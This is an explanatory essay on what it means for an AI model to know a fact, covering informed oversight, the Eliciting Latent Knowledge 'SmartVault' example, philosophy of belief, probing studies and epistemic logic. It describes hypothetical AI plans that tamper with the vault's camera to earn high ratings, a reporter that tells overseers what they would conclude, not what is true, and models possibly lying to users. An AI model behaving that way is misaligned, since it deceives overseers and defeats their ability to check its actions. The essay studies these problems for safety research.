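# Represented and merely computable knowledge: what counts as something an AI model knows

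## The question and six test cases

A fact can be available to an AI model in more than one way. A model represents a fact if some current state of the model stands for it. A fact is merely computable if the model has everything it needs to derive the fact but hasn't yet done so. Models also act on regularities that nobody wrote into them and that no single part of them represents. It is unclear which of these should count as knowing. Ordinary usage doesn't help much, since most people would hesitate over whether they "know" the product of two numbers they have never multiplied but could multiply in a few seconds. The question matters in practice because one well-known proposal for keeping AI systems safe requires a supervisor to find out everything the system knows.

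### Where a fact can be in a language model

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. Some of the numbers are weights, which training sets and which then stay the same from one use of the model to the next. The others are activations, which the network computes for each particular input. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, a forward pass yields one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model then adds the token to the text so far and runs again on the longer text.

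The network's design limits how many successive steps a forward pass can contain, and the limit is the same for hard and easy questions. A model can perform more steps by writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces for its own use before answering. Each token of that text requires another forward pass, and later passes can use the intermediate results recorded in the text so far.

There are several places to look for a fact. If a model can name a country's capital without consulting anything, the information must be in its weights in some form. If the model is processing a video of a ball, the place to look for the ball's position is the activations. The product of two large numbers may be in neither place until the model works it out, perhaps within one forward pass or over a hundred tokens of chain of thought.

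### Why an overseer has to ask

Developers commonly train models by rewarding outputs that an overseer judges to be good. The overseer may be a person, a person with software, or another model. If the overseer knows less than the model about an action's consequences, a good action and one that only looks good earn the same reward. Suppose someone asks a model for an original story and the model copies one from an obscure book. The overseer cannot search every book, so it finds the story excellent and approves it. Training then makes the model more likely to copy again.

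The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "informed oversight" to the requirement that an overseer know everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Seeing everything the agent sees is not enough. An agent that defends a computer network and its human overseer may watch the same bits cross the same interface, but only the agent may have learned to recognise an attack in them. Greater computing power is not enough either, because training can lead an agent to a consideration that even a cleverer overseer has no efficient way to find. One remedy is to let the overseer inspect the agent's thinking as well as its action. A 2016 entry on the forum LessWrong, *informed oversight*, notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about the agent's mental architecture, and that a solution with weaker assumptions would be preferable.

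Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents the principle as a sufficient condition. It uses "misalignment" for harmful outputs that a system produces for reasons of its own that its designers would not endorse. People could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs. The quotation marks around "knew" are DeepMind's. The guarantee depends on what that word means, which the principle leaves open. The overseer has a large job even if "knew" covers only what the model represented at that moment, and the job may be endless if it also covers whatever the model could have worked out.

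DeepMind's plan has a more modest aim, informed oversight of one input and one output at a time. A common approach is an amplified overseer, a human judge helped by many copies of a model, each answering part of the question. The judge splits "is this plan safe?" into smaller questions, and the copies split those again until a person can check each piece directly. It is doubtful that the pieces together cover everything a trained network has learned.

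Researchers use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model has but its questioner lacks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that "latent" is relative to whoever is asking. A variable is latent for the developers if they have no measurement of it, whether or not the AI has one. Even when neither has measured the variable and both have the same observations, the AI can know more about it. For example, an AI looking at the same scene as a person may make much better guesses about the shapes and distances of objects because it has learned a more precise model of the world. The paper's other example is Neptune, which was once a latent variable in astronomers' model of the solar system. Knowledge of this kind has to be inferred, and the inference may be complete, partial or not yet started.

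Some evidence suggests that present models hold more information than they express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites three relevant studies. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that a model's activations can predict whether a claim it generates is true, even when the text itself is misleading. Burns and colleagues (2022) found directions in models' activations that track truth, without using labelled examples. The last two studies concern information that an outsider could already read from the activations. They are evidence about what models represent, but they leave open whether a model knows a fact that it could derive but has not.

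### The SmartVault

Most later discussion starts from an example by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they do not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they leave that to an AI.

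The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate some of these forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search then looks for the actions whose forecast would get the best rating. People don't need to understand the actions, many of which are far too complicated for them to understand.

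But some sequences of actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast video still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so these sequences get a high rating. The owners could install more cameras that monitor one another. Christiano and colleagues consider this a sensible precaution but an unsatisfactory solution, because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan and because the owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

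The owners would rather ask the predictor. It correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering, so its calculations almost certainly take the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" that the picture is false (the quotation marks are again in the original). The owners therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's computation of what is going on and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened, and hope that it will keep answering honestly in the hard cases.

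Training might not produce an honest reporter. One reporter that would do well in training is what the Alignment Research Center's report calls the direct translator, which puts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. Another is the human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on the easy cases, so there is no evident reason for training to favour the direct translator. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, since it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a plan is good enough to fool a human observer, which is when the owners need the reporter.

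The direct translator may have to do more than read out an answer that the predictor already has. To make the example precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such variable and instead have one for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The translator then has to search the points for the diamond and check which of the human's options its location falls under.

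This is a simple function of the predictor's variables, as Christiano and colleagues say, but the reporter still has to compute it. Until the reporter runs, the predictor contains coordinates and may contain nothing with the value "inside the vault".

Translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms can also take a lot of computation. An appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" replaces the vault with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor keeps track of possible histories of the cells. The people see only total counts of cells over large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move diagonally. To give the probability that an object is at a certain place, the translator has to search each history for the matching pattern of cells and add up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The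 matching work grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. For big enough objects, the report suggests, honest translation could take more computation than simulating the human. There is no obvious point between looking up a coordinate and running a search this large at which reading off what the predictor knows turns into working out something new.

The report has no formal definition of knowledge to settle such cases. It lists seven informal criteria, three of them about how the model's success depends on the fact, and leaves the final decision to human judgement. It does without a formal definition because every approach its authors had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. Testing proposals on such clear cases is a fair way to reject bad ones, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide when an overseer has found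 out enough, because that person will also meet disputed cases.

### The six cases

The following cases differ in where the fact is, what it would cost to obtain, and whether anything the model does depends on it.

1. The stored fact. Ottawa is the capital of Canada. A language model has this in its weights and gives it when somebody asks.
2. The short sum. 26 × 37 = 962. The model can multiply, but it has not yet multiplied these two numbers.
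3. The vault question. The model represents where the diamond is and where the walls of the vault are. It has not computed whether the diamond is inside.
4. The hard factorisation. The model holds a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody can afford the computation that would recover the primes.
5. The unwritten rule. A chess program plays as if it believed that the queen should come out early. No line of the program says so.
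6. The idle variable. The model keeps track of what is behind a screen, and none of its outputs depends on it.

The hard factorisation resembles the short sum in that the answer follows by arithmetic from numbers the model already has, and no further observation of the world could add anything. A computer can even check a proposed pair of primes almost instantly by multiplying them. The two cases differ in how much computation it takes to find the answer. A 2,048-bit number has 617 decimal digits, and known factoring methods become impractically slow well before that length.

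Answering the vault question takes about as little computation as the short sum. But the information needed to answer it describes one particular scene and is in the activations only while the model is processing that scene. An overseer also has the most reason to care about this case, because the owners wanted to know whether the diamond is inside.

The chess program, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous, has no stored sentence about queens and no calculation that would produce one. An observer infers the rule by watching it play. In the idle variable case, someone could study every output of the model without learning that it tracks what is behind the screen. They would find out only by reading its activations.

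## Beliefs that are active, stored or only ready to be formed

Philosophers commonly treat knowledge as a kind of belief that is true and well supported. They disagree about what else it requires, but Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) write in *Are Language Models Rational?* that it is almost universally accepted that knowing something requires believing it. On that view, a model that has no belief about a fact doesn't know it. So it helps to begin with what philosophers say about when a person has a belief, including one the person isn't thinking about or has never had occasion to form.

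### Recalling a belief and forming one

An occurrent belief is active in present thought. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but isn't thinking about. The distinction rests on a more general one between dispositions and events. Salt, for example, is soluble in water even when it is dry. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it for several days, until a video about molluscs brings the fact to mind. Most philosophers of mind would say that a representation of the fact was in Kai's memory all along, a view called representationalism.

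Many obvious facts were never stored in anyone's memory. An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is that Ronald McDonald, the McDonald's clown, was not president of the United States. Few people have ever thought about this, but anyone would agree at once. The question is whether they already believed it before anyone asked.

In "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994), the philosopher Robert Audi argued that being disposed to believe something is different from already believing it. Someone with a dispositional belief already has the belief and only needs to retrieve it, while someone with a disposition to believe is ready to form the belief on considering the question. In his textbook *Epistemology*, Audi compares the mind to a computer. An occurrent belief is like text on the screen, and a dispositional belief is like text in memory that the user can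 scroll to. A disposition to believe is like a sum that the computer hasn't stored but has everything it needs to calculate and display.

One argument for this line is that it requires fewer stored beliefs. People can form an obvious belief about as fast as they can recall one, so a quick answer doesn't prove that they already held the belief. Their readiness to form it is enough to explain the answer. If each quick answer also required a stored belief, people would have to store a great many, because a person who can count would agree just as quickly that 4 is greater than 3, that 5 is greater than 3, and so on without end. In *Doxasticism*, Audi (2019) extends the point to perception and recollection. He argues that the mind can respond to the information they carry while forming far fewer beliefs than philosophers tend to suppose.

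The difference between holding a belief and being ready to form it also matters for explaining what people do. A driver who believes that a bridge is closed takes another road, while one who has read two notices that together imply the closure, but hasn't connected them, drives to the bridge.

If a model is at all like a person in these respects, it may have a dispositional belief that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, but it is only disposed to believe that 26 × 37 = 962. The prime factors of the 2,048-bit number fit neither category, because considering the question would not produce them. Audi's distinction is less precise about cases between the multiplication and the factoring, because "on considering the question" sets no limit on how long that may take.

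### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* holds that to believe something is to match a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to go there when they want one, would be surprised to find none, and is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. A person who matches this profile closely enough has the belief, whether or not it is stored as an item in their memory. Extraversion is similar, in that a person can be extraverted without having a particular item in their head that makes them sociable.

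This changes what Audi's question is about. Most people would be astonished by a photograph of Ronald McDonald taking the oath of office, and they already reason and act as though this had never happened. On the pattern view, they arguably believed that it hadn't happened even before anyone asked. But someone who hears that 26 × 37 is 972 will probably feel no surprise, so they lack much of the pattern for believing that it is 962. The pattern view can still separate the obvious fact from the short sum, but it puts the boundary in a different place from Audi and makes it a matter of degree.

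Schwitzgebel counts the handling of intermediate cases as an advantage. In a draft on the Gulf Between Occurrent Judgment and Dispositional Belief, he discusses a person who sincerely affirms that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as if they were not. The person's judgment when speaking departs from their general dispositions, and it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it.

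An old objection to dispositional theories is that a belief may have almost no effect on behaviour. In 1937 a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had every reason to act like someone who approved of them. Schwitzgebel answers by including private dispositions, such as silent disapproval and unspoken conclusions. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these amendments fail. The amendments are also awkward to apply to a language model. It is at best very hard to establish whether a model feels surprise. A model may draw conclusions that it doesn't write down, but finding them requires looking at its internal structure, which dispositional theories were supposed to treat as only incidental.

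### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that beliefs can be stored outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes. In their view, Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory.

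Clark and Chalmers say this only of information that meets certain conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, can find the entry easily, and trusts it without checking. He also wrote the entry because he had accepted the information, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. A telephone directory in a library meets none of these conditions.

One objection is that Otto has to read the entry first, so perhaps he believed only that the address was in the notebook and was disposed to form a belief about the museum. Clark and Chalmers think this makes the explanation of his trip needlessly complicated, since nobody explains Inga's trip by a belief about the contents of her memory. Even if they are right, Audi's distinction between stored beliefs and beliefs a person is only ready to form still applies. Suppose the notebook lists the addresses of two museums but doesn't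 say which is nearer to Otto's home. He can work that out from the entries, but he hasn't stored it.

### Weights, activations and the text in between

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the first distinction to language models, placing dispositional representations in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations that a prompt produces. They say "representations" rather than "beliefs" because the philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to evidence. By that standard, the weights, which stay fixed in use, might hold lasting representations that guide the model but aren't beliefs, while the activations, which respond to what a user writes, could be beliefs.

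The mapping suits the stored fact about Ottawa, but it fits some other cases badly.

Suppose a user mentions early in a long conversation that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and then asks for help with a recipe. The model can still supply the day of the meeting whenever the user asks, so this information behaves like a dispositional belief, even though it isn't in the weights and the model isn't using it for the recipe. It is available through the context window, the text a model can draw on in its current run. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, later tokens can also take information from activations at earlier ones, so activations can hold stored information as well as information in use.

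Like Otto's notebook, the context window is always at hand, and the model generally relies on what it contains. But the text disappears when the conversation ends, and the model may never have accepted it before it appeared there. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) accordingly distinguishes two ways a model's beliefs could change, through training that alters the weights and through new information in a prompt.

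A second difficulty concerns activations that never affect an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small model that reads a fact off another model's activations. It could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the language model might not have represented the board. Its activations carried the list of moves, and the probe could have learned the rules and worked out the position from that list itself. To test this, the researchers altered the activations to match a different position, and the language model's predictions changed to moves that fitted the altered board.

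If the predictions had stayed the same, the board would have been like the idle variable behind the screen. Under the mapping alone, it would still have counted as occurrent, because it would have been present in the activations. Excluding it requires a further condition, which Goldstein and Levinstein draw from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: a representation has to help cause the system's behaviour.

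Weights that yield a fact under only one wording are harder to classify. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested models with pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" Models with about 100 million weights, small by present standards, scored below 70% for consistency across wordings. If a model names the team in reply to only one of these questions, its weights must contain the information in some form. A representationalist can say that the model has the belief but retrieves it only when given the right cue. People also recall things more easily with some prompts than with others. On Schwitzgebel's view, such a model would be another in-between case.

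Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the beliefs are stable and the model says different things to please different users. Under the second reply, inconsistent answers would be evidence of lying, but confirming this would require a way to find out what the model believes without relying on what it says.

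### Which internal states qualify

In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should try to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a particular claim. Identifying the concepts active in a model is not enough, because "diamond" and "vault" may both be active whether the model believes the diamond is in the vault, wants it there, or is merely considering the possibility. Chalmers sets researchers the challenge of "thought logging", or building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. He finds that existing methods, including probes and the study of chains of thought, each have strengths and weaknesses for this task.

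Occurrent attitudes suit a log because they begin and end at particular times. A log of dispositional beliefs would need a vast initial entry for everything in the weights, and a list of what the model is disposed to believe might never be complete. In the vault case, an accurate log of occurrent beliefs would have no entry for "the diamond is inside" until some computation produced that conclusion.

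Whoever keeps such a log also has to decide which states count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people can learn words from a dictionary, or about wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They argue that a belief, unlike a piece of information or an act of imagination, is defective if it is false. In a model that has only learned to continue text, the function of internal states is to help predict text. If a simpler but false picture of the world predicted the text better, its falsity would not make it defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models do not generally have beliefs, but that models with further training for truthfulness may well have them. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can reward only what they take to be true.

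Herrmann and Levinstein give less weight to the purpose of training. Evolution favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that a text predictor tracks the truth in the same way and still deny that this is the purpose of its states. The two groups disagree about whether a belief needs the right purpose or only the right role. Herrmann and Levinstein require only the role, and propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

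The first is accuracy. On settled questions that a model should be able to answer, the representation should mostly be true, because otherwise it couldn't explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is a weak test. Azaria and Mitchell's probes for truth did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

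Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. A model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the measurement should work for "and" and "not" as well as for simple sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but researchers can check whether a model treats both answers as true. Properties other than truth can also be coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe, so a method that looks only for coherence can find one of those instead.

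Uniformity means that a model should represent truth the same way whether a sentence is about cities or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein want this mainly because researchers need to measure beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. They report some weak evidence against it: the pattern of activations that marks truth seems to differ even between sentences about cities and their negations.

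Their last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation in deciding what to output, which excludes the idle variable. Suppose a model believes that umbrellas keep people dry and recommends one for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift the model's representation of that claim towards false and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the belief. Use is harder to test for beliefs like this than for the Othello board, because a model may use the same true belief to inform one person and deceive another.

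Researchers generally apply these tests by showing the model a sentence and inspecting the result, which makes it hard to tell a stored belief from a new one. Given "26 × 37 = 962", a model may do the multiplication during its forward pass and mark the sentence as true before the probe reads anything. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions identify a belief at the time of measurement, so a representation can meet all four even if it formed only in response to the test sentence.

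### Knowledge that stays inside

A simple way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Hofweber and colleagues use this to measure confidence. They take the probability that the model will assent when asked whether p is true, as(p), and the probability that it will dissent, ds(p). The model's confidence in p is then as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)). If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, and otherwise avoids the question, its confidence is 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues say that this measure captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that lies.

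In "Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" (2025), Gekhman and colleagues tested whether models have factual knowledge that they don't reveal. They score each candidate answer to a question and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. They define the model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in five of them, the model's knowledge of that question is 5/6.

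The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which anyone running it can observe. For internal scores, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to judge from the activations whether an answer is correct. They call knowledge hidden when internal scores give a higher result than external ones. They tested three open-weight models, which had to answer factual questions from their weights alone, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

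Internal scores were higher than external scores for all three models, by a relative average of 40%. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is similar to a person who can't recall a name but immediately recognizes it in a list. These cases are good evidence that the weights store the answers, because most facts of this sort, such as who married whom, can't be worked out from the question. However, the 40% figure depends on the probe, which could have learned from labelled answers to combine signals that the model itself never combines. If so, it would be in doubt whether the model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition for exactly those answers it never gave.

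### How firmly a model holds a belief

Even when a model gives an answer reliably, the belief behind it may be shallow. In "Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" (2025), Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models and tested whether these affected reasoning on related matters, including rough numerical estimates several steps removed from the implanted fact. They also challenged the models and told them to scrutinise their own beliefs, and used probes to compare the models' representations of implanted facts with those of facts learned in the ordinary way.

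Slocum and colleagues had the most success implanting a fact when they trained the model further on many machine-written documents consistent with it. Stating the fact in a prompt or editing the weights directly did not implant it deeply. Facts learned from the documents often behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were easily dislodged, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. Tests of this kind reveal much more of Schwitzgebel's pattern than a direct question can, and the probes add a representationalist check.

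A model can also pass every test of what its belief implies now and still update that belief wrongly on new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) studied this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. After one more head, the estimate based on two tosses rises to 0.6, while the estimate based on forty rises only to about 0.51.

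Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is equivalent to. This weight is different from the weights of a network. To measure it, they added m new tosses to the prompt. If the final answer depends on the old proportion of heads with slope a and on the new proportion with slope S, the old belief's weight is m × a/S observations. For an ideal observer, this equals n, the number of tosses already seen.

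In one experiment, researchers gave models either the full sequence of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. For six models run locally, the researchers took cases where the two forms led to nearly the same estimate and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the sequence. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the sequence as after the summary, and the sixth treated the two alike. Across nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the models weighted the 64 tosses as if they were 20 to 53 observations when given the sequence, and 9 to 151 when given the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

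Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead estimate the answer from the text each time they are asked. This fits what happened when the researchers wrote an answer directly into the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models, with no tosses in the text to support it. The answer survived a neutral passage about a library, but sixteen new tosses largely erased it. A third model, with a different architecture, kept the answer about as well as it kept ordinary evidence. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote the counts into their chain of thought, and the 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 observations in either form.

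If this account is right, many of the models' estimates about the coin are what Audi calls dispositions to believe, rather than stored beliefs. The tosses are stored in the context window, as addresses are in Otto's notebook, and the model is ready to form an estimate from them when a question requires one. Writing down the counts gives it a more useful record to consult. The experiments cover only what a model learns within one conversation, so they don't settle how it holds facts in its weights. Li and colleagues suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then checking whether contrary evidence changes both predictions at the same rate.

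## Facts that follow from what is known but have not been worked out

Someone who knows the multiplication tables and the method of long multiplication knows enough to work out 26 × 37. Audi would say that this person is only disposed to believe the answer. Under the standard logic of knowledge, though, the person already knows it, along with every other truth of arithmetic. Hardly anyone thinks this describes real people or machines, but it has proved difficult to say which consequences of a person's knowledge should count as known.

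### Hintikka's logic of knowledge

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Someone who hasn't looked outside can't rule out the worlds in which it is raining, but a glance through the window may rule them out. A person knows a claim p, written Kp, if p is true in every world their information leaves open.

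A closure rule follows from this definition:

If Kp and K(p → q), then Kq.

The arrow means "if p, then q". Suppose a driver has read one notice saying that today is a holiday and another saying that the bridge closes on holidays. Both claims are true in every world compatible with her information, so the bridge is closed in all of those worlds. By Hintikka's definition, she knows that it is closed, even if she has not drawn that conclusion.

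On its own, the closure rule extends a person's knowledge only through implications they know. But the truths of logic and mathematics hold in every possible world, so they hold in every world that anyone's information leaves open. In Hintikka's logic, everyone therefore knows all of these truths, including the logical implications, and by closure knows everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Under it, the answer to the hard factorisation counts as known, just like the answer to the short sum. Anyone who knows the positions of the diamond and the walls also counts as knowing whether the diamond is in the vault, even before computing anything, because those positions settle it.

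The same approach gives odd results for belief. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, imagine a student, Mary, who writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. No possible world makes both of her answers true, so the set of worlds that fit her beliefs is empty. Hintikka's analysis has Mary believe p if p is true throughout that set, and any claim at all is true throughout an empty set. She therefore believes everything, including that iⁱ is an imaginary number, although she has no concept of an imaginary number. (It is in fact a real number, about 0.208.)

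Tancredi and Sharvit propose a different test. "Mary believes p" is true if the person judging the sentence can infer p after provisionally accepting some of Mary's beliefs, and the judge may add beliefs of their own. If Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4, a judge who knows that 1 + 4 = 5 can report that she believes 2 + 2 = 5. The report sounds right even though Mary never wrote that equation. Ordinary talk about models therefore needs care, because someone who looks at the predictor's coordinates and says that it knows the diamond is inside the vault may have supplied the last step of the reasoning themselves.

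Hintikka's logic remains useful for describing information. Computer scientists use it to work out what follows from the messages a processor has received, whether or not the processor has drawn those conclusions. But the same formula can misdescribe what an agent can use, because the agent may not have worked out what follows from its information.

### Three repairs

Hector Levesque's "A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief" (1984) distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actively holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that would be true if the explicit ones were. Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations so that an agent would not have to explicitly believe every consequence of its explicit beliefs. A sentence can be true, false, both or neither in a situation.

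In the bridge example, let p be "today is a holiday" and q be "the bridge is closed". Levesque reads p → q as "either not p, or q". A situation that makes p both true and false supports both of the driver's beliefs, p and "not p, or q", but it need not support q. So the driver can hold both beliefs explicitly without explicitly believing that the bridge is closed. She still believes it implicitly, because implicit belief considers only ordinary possible worlds.

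This blocks the unwanted inference, but for a strange reason. The driver hasn't put two notices together, and nothing suggests that she has contradictory thoughts about the holiday. Yet in Levesque's logic, she must explicitly believe that either the bridge is closed or today both is and isn't a holiday. Explicit beliefs also remain closed under a weaker logic, in which anyone who believes p believes "p or r" for every r. This weaker logic allows fast checking. If the sentences are in a certain standard form, a computer can check whether one explicit belief follows from another in time proportional to the product of their lengths. But the logic limits only the kinds of inference and not their number, so a person explicitly believes whatever follows from her explicit beliefs by permitted steps, even if it takes a thousand of them.

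Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept Hintikka's worlds and added a filter. In "Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning" (1988), each agent has a set of sentences of which it is aware. It explicitly knows p if it knows p in Hintikka's sense and is also aware of p:

Xp = Kp and Ap.

Mary, who has no concept of an imaginary number, is not aware of the sentence about iⁱ and so has no explicit belief about it. The driver does not know that the bridge is closed if that sentence is missing from the set of sentences she is aware of. Fagin and Halpern deliberately left open what awareness is. It could mean having the right concepts, or being able to work out within a given time whether a sentence is true.

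Only the awareness filter keeps explicit knowledge from being closed under implication, and on the most natural reading it lets too much through. Anyone who is aware of "if p, then q" is presumably aware of q, which is part of it. Then X(p → q) guarantees Aq, Hintikka's closure rule gives Kq, and the two together give Xq, so explicit knowledge is closed under implication after all. A model that understands numerals and multiplication would be aware of every sentence of the form "a × b = c", and would explicitly know all the true ones, including the one that gives the factors of the 2,048-bit number. Reading awareness as a time limit avoids this, but then the time limit determines what counts as known, and the possible worlds add little.

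Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi include computation in the definition of knowledge. In "Algorithmic Knowledge" (1994), an agent has some data and a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for a given sentence. The agent algorithmically knows p if the procedure returns "yes" for p. The procedure may return "yes" for p and for p → q but "?" for q, so closure can fail simply because the procedure doesn't find the answer. A procedure is sound if it returns "yes" only when the agent's information guarantees p. Without that requirement, an agent whose procedure always returned "yes" would algorithmically know everything.

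This definition seems to suit AI models, since they run procedures, but applying it requires deciding which procedure is the model's own. It could be one forward pass, a forward pass followed by ten thousand tokens of chain of thought, or the same with a calculator attached. Each gives a different body of knowledge. Unless a time limit is added, the definition also counts a program that would try every possible divisor of the 2,048-bit number as knowing its factors, even though the program would run for far longer than the age of the universe.

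Even with a time limit, the definition of algorithmic knowledge can count a program as knowing an answer it can't find. If a program that can only multiply is given the sentence "this number is the product of these two primes", with the correct primes filled in, it multiplies them and returns "yes" almost at once. By the definition, it knows the factorisation, yet it can't produce the factors when asked for them. This happens because algorithmic knowledge applies to complete sentences, and a complete sentence can include the answer that was hard to find.

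### Kirsh's cost of access

David Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) argues that the degree to which information is explicit in a system depends on how much computation a particular user needs to get it out, not on whether it is written down somewhere inside. The numeral "5" and the expression "the cube root of 125" stand for the same number, but the expression requires a calculation. The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 is also 5, and for most people this is much less explicit, though someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can recall it.

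Even in written language, a reader can see every word and still need some time to work out the meaning. "Police police police police police," for example, is a grammatical English sentence meaning that police whom other police supervise themselves supervise police. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists Kirsh's conditions for explicit symbols: the user must be able to tell them apart easily, identify them trivially, and read them in constant time, meaning that reading them takes no longer when the problem gets bigger.

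A stored fact can therefore be less explicit than one nobody has yet worked out. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another. A program that stores all the products in a randomly ordered list has to read about 4,050 entries on average to find 26 × 37. A program with no list can calculate the answer, 962, with four one-digit multiplications and a few additions. By Kirsh's measure, the product is more explicit in the program without the list. If the list were in order, the stored product would be more explicit, even though the list would contain the same facts.

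In language models too, a merely computable fact can be easier to retrieve than a represented one. Gekhman and colleagues found answers that a probe could identify from a model's activations but that the model didn't produce in 1,000 attempts. The answer to a small sum that the same model gets right on its first try would be easier for it to produce, even if the sum had never appeared in its training data. Whether a fact is represented or merely computable is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use it.

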